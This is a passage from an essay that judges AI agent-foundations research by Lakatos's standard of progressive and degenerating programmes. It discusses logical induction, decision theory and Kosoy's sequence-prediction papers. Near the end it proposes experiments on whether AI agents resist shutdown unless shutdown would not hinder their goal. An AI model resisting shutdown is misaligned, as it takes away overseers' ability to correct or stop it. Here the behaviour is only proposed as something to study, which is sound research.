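This falls towards zero as m grows. In a universe with infinitely many ravens, the law that all ravens are black therefore has probability zero, however many black ravens anyone has seen. Carnap replied that scientists can make do with a high probability that the law will hold in the next instance. Lakatos thought Carnap had abandoned his original problem, because his theory of how evidence supports scientific laws no longer needed the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap was by the end writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

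Most philosophers thought Carnap had won his long argument with Popper, and Lakatos accepted that Popper's supposed refutations had all failed. Carnap's programme solved many of its problems, and each solution raised new ones, so it always looked active. Lakatos warned that such momentum "may carry away the research workers and cause them to forget" why they began. A problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving a different problem from the one they set out to solve, is progressive if the new problem is more interesting and degenerating if it is less interesting. In the extreme case of degeneration, researchers work only on problems that they have created themselves.

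An obvious weakness of the standard is that Lakatos gave no way to measure how interesting a problem is. Philosophers also still dispute his verdict, as in the article *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*. But the standard suits agent foundations because critics rarely dispute the field's proofs. If a programme can degenerate while proving true theorems, correct theorems don't show that it is progressing.

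### Three cases

Logical induction is several steps removed from AI safety. A safe AI should be able to trust its successors, but Löb's theorem gets in the way if it relies on proof to do so. Probabilities might avoid the obstacle, but that requires a theory of probability for claims that nobody has proved. Researchers met each problem while trying to solve the one before, as Carnap did. But the last problem is older than the field, since Good, Gaifman and Hacking had all worked on it before the field existed. Logical induction also improves on Carnap's rule where Lakatos attacked it, because the probability a logical inductor gives a true general law never sinks to zero, even if the law has no proof.

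By Lakatos's standard, the shift to asking how to hold rational beliefs about mathematics is progressive, since that question matters to philosophers and statisticians who have never thought about AI. But the shift's contribution to the original problem is incomplete, because ten years later researchers still lack a way to turn a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs into a safe decision to build a successor.

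Work on functional decision theory stayed closer to the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that an AI would not discard once it could rewrite itself, and they tested candidates on Newcomb's problem, which Nozick had published decades earlier. The problem has become more practical now that two copies of one model may negotiate with each other. But the theory still lacks an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions. Causal decision theory doesn't need one, so in Lakatos's terms this is a problem of the programme's own making. That would matter less if the theory settled the cases it was built for, but MacAskill doubted that it settles even Newcomb's problem.

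Kosoy's recent work looks the most like Carnap's urns. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) is about guessing the next symbol in a sequence. Its name comes from stringology, the study of algorithms that operate on strings. Solomonoff's method sets the standard but is uncomputable. Neural networks are fast and very successful, but there are few strong guarantees about how often they will be wrong. Kosoy wants algorithms that are fast, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and are almost always right in the long run on a rich class of sequences.

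Her best-known ingredient is LZ77, a compression method that zip files still use. It cuts a sequence into blocks, each of them the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier, while a symbol that has never occurred before gets a block to itself. To predict the next symbol, Kosoy's algorithm finds every earlier place where the current, unfinished block occurred, and each place votes for the symbol that followed it there. If the winning symbol is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong, and they drop out. A sequence of n symbols has fewer than n places that can vote, so within any block the algorithm makes at most log₂ n such mistakes, plus perhaps one on the block's first symbol. If the sequence has m blocks, then

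mistakes ≤ m × (1 + log₂ n)

One of Kosoy's examples is the Fibonacci word. It starts with 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the previous two, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but its first million symbols form only 29 blocks, so the algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes on them. Meir Feder and colleagues published a predictor based on a related compression method in 1992, but its guarantee allows the excess errors on such sequences to grow almost as fast as the sequence.

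The same paper gives a general law about when prediction is possible. For any measure of complexity, some algorithm makes few mistakes on simple sequences exactly when there are few enough simple sequences. Roughly, the number of sequences with complexity at most m must not be much larger than 2^m. The law ignores computing time, so the algorithm may be too slow to use.

The sequels are more worrying. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) introduces "zipline programs", which build a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, so that "aaa" and "bcb" make "abacab". It gives a predictor for a broad class of such sequences but no useful limit on the predictor's memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts the programs to orderly layers, which yields a faster predictor with limited memory for a narrower class. It leaves open two questions that nobody could have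 asked before the series began: whether that trade-off is unavoidable, and whether memory must grow exponentially with the number of different kinds of interleaving allowed.

There is a good answer to the charge. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* set out to repair defects of AIXI, including its uncomputability, and Kosoy regards the gap between theory and practical algorithms as the most serious criticism of her agenda. Her sub-problems are leading her towards programs that people can run, whereas Carnap's led him away from science. The test is whether later papers deal with noisy data or with an agent that has to act, since so far the sequences follow exact rules and the algorithms only observe. If later papers only add more varieties of zipline, Lakatos's description will fit her agenda.

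### The verdicts of people involved

In 2017 Dewey assessed MIRI's work on agent foundations for Open Philanthropy. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory and that mistakes in designing advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he gave the research only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work took place, and about 10% once he allowed for other approaches, such as training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. He doubted that these also fully explained AI researchers' lack of interest, which he counted as evidence against the research.

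Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix that system's problems, and he thought such cases were the most likely thing to raise his estimate. Some partial cases now exist. Dragonevskiy adapted the traders of logical induction to find inconsistencies in language models and train them away, and Thornley's gaps became a training method. Both are early experiments on small systems. Dewey's main doubt, that the first advanced AI systems would be hard to describe in the field's terms, looks better founded now than when he wrote.

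MIRI's own statements are harder to read as verdicts on the theory. Its 2020 admission of failure concerned an unpublished project begun in 2017. Lakatos asked scientists to keep a public record of such failures, and MIRI did announce this one, but outsiders can learn little from it while the details remain secret. Its 2024 statement was about running out of time, which can happen to a progressive programme too. In 2026, an early contributor whose work underlies the theorem on cooperation by proof was blunter, and saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems now under development. The contributor values it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy.

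Altair's case for working without experiments drew a long argument in the comments, where one commenter compared the field to string theory. The commenter argued that both fields choose subjects nobody can test (the smallest scales and the very early universe for string theory, idealized superintelligences for agent foundations) and use observations mainly as targets for fitting their models. In his replies in *Agent foundations*, Altair called this a misconception. He said he wants a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality. By his account, he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to test. After more than three years of work, he would not be surprised to need several more.

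The comparison with string theory is unfair to agent foundations in that anyone with a computer can run an AI agent, whereas testing string theory directly would take energies far beyond any accelerator. The field's isolation from experiment is therefore avoidable. But the comparison is also generous, because agent foundations has no measured constants that a theory of agents must reproduce, so a bad theory can survive longer. As another commenter explained, string theory has a great many possible solutions, and the real test is whether one of them gives the measured masses and forces, which are hard to calculate.

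Another researcher in the thread offered a successful prediction. Solomonoff's theory defines a "universal" distribution, roughly the output of randomly chosen programs. The researcher had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting such output without any training for it, and apparently they are. The researcher admitted that the connection is very loose. The result is also easy to explain in other ways, because a model trained on vast amounts of text and code should be good at spotting short patterns. Still, the work began with an idea from the field and ended with a measurement, which Altair's critics had said never happens. Not everyone in the field wants more work of this kind. Fernand0 titled one post in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* "'AF needs empirical grounding' is a meaningless valley of compromise".

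In *What just happened?*, Ngo defends the programme mostly by attacking its rival. He concedes that Christiano, who advocated working with existing methods, made the better forecasts, since AI has advanced gradually and without new insight into intelligence. In Lakatos's terms, the rival predicted novel facts. But Ngo thinks the research strategy that went with those forecasts did more to advance AI's capabilities than its safety. For example, safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed ways to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that wasn't, and it used the method in ChatGPT.

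If Ngo is right, the rival programme was both progressive and harmful, which is possible because Lakatos's standard measures the growth of knowledge, not its effects. So Ngo's history cannot show that agent foundations is progressing, though it gives people a reason to want the programme to succeed. His confidence that it will succeed rests on the belief that agency has simple laws.

On the evidence so far, agent foundations resembles Carnap's programme more than it resembles Marxism, which Lakatos thought was degenerating because its predictions kept failing and its defenders excused each failure. Like Carnap's programme, agent foundations has produced good theorems while moving further from its original problem, although logical induction and the training of preferential gaps don't fit that description. Lakatos allowed that degenerating programmes could recover, so even a judgement that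 agent foundations is degenerating would not oblige anyone to give it up.

### Agents to test, and machines that prove theorems

In 2025 Altair could say that powerful agents did not exist and that the models of the time did not show what he wanted to understand. AI agents now carry out long software projects, choosing the intermediate steps themselves, which makes several of the field's claims testable.

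The procedure from the 2025 theorem on world models is one example. An experimenter could offer an agent pairs of long goals, infer from its choices the probabilities it assigns to events in its software environment, and compare them with the actual frequencies. The results could not refute the theorem, but if agents that complete long projects chose as though they had a poor model of their surroundings, the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal would be too strong to describe them. Experimenters could test Omohundro's account in a similar way, by varying whether an agent's replacement will finish its task and checking whether the agent stops resisting shutdown when shutdown would not hinder its goal. A clear result either way would distinguish instrumental reasoning from imitation better than the existing experiments do.

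AI systems also now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they already take part in agent foundations research. In her paper on layered ziplines, Kosoy reports that she created the core mathematics herself and gave AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, detailed notes with high-level sketches of the proofs. The systems wrote most of the text outside the introduction, filled in technical details, and found some minor errors in her notes and proposed corrections. She reviewed what they wrote.

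Lakatos's 1968 standard matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Carnap's programme took decades to move from studying scientific theories to studying coloured balls. If each solved problem raises two more and a machine can solve both by the next morning, a programme could drift as far in a few months, and counting its new theorems would not show whether it had. Researchers would have to compare their current problem with the original one much more often than Lakatos suggested. *We are confused about agency* offers a useful way to do this. It argues that the field is confused about particular aspects of agency, not agency as a whole, and that researchers should describe those confusions narrowly. Researchers who listed them before the proofs arrived could then check which ones the theorems had removed.
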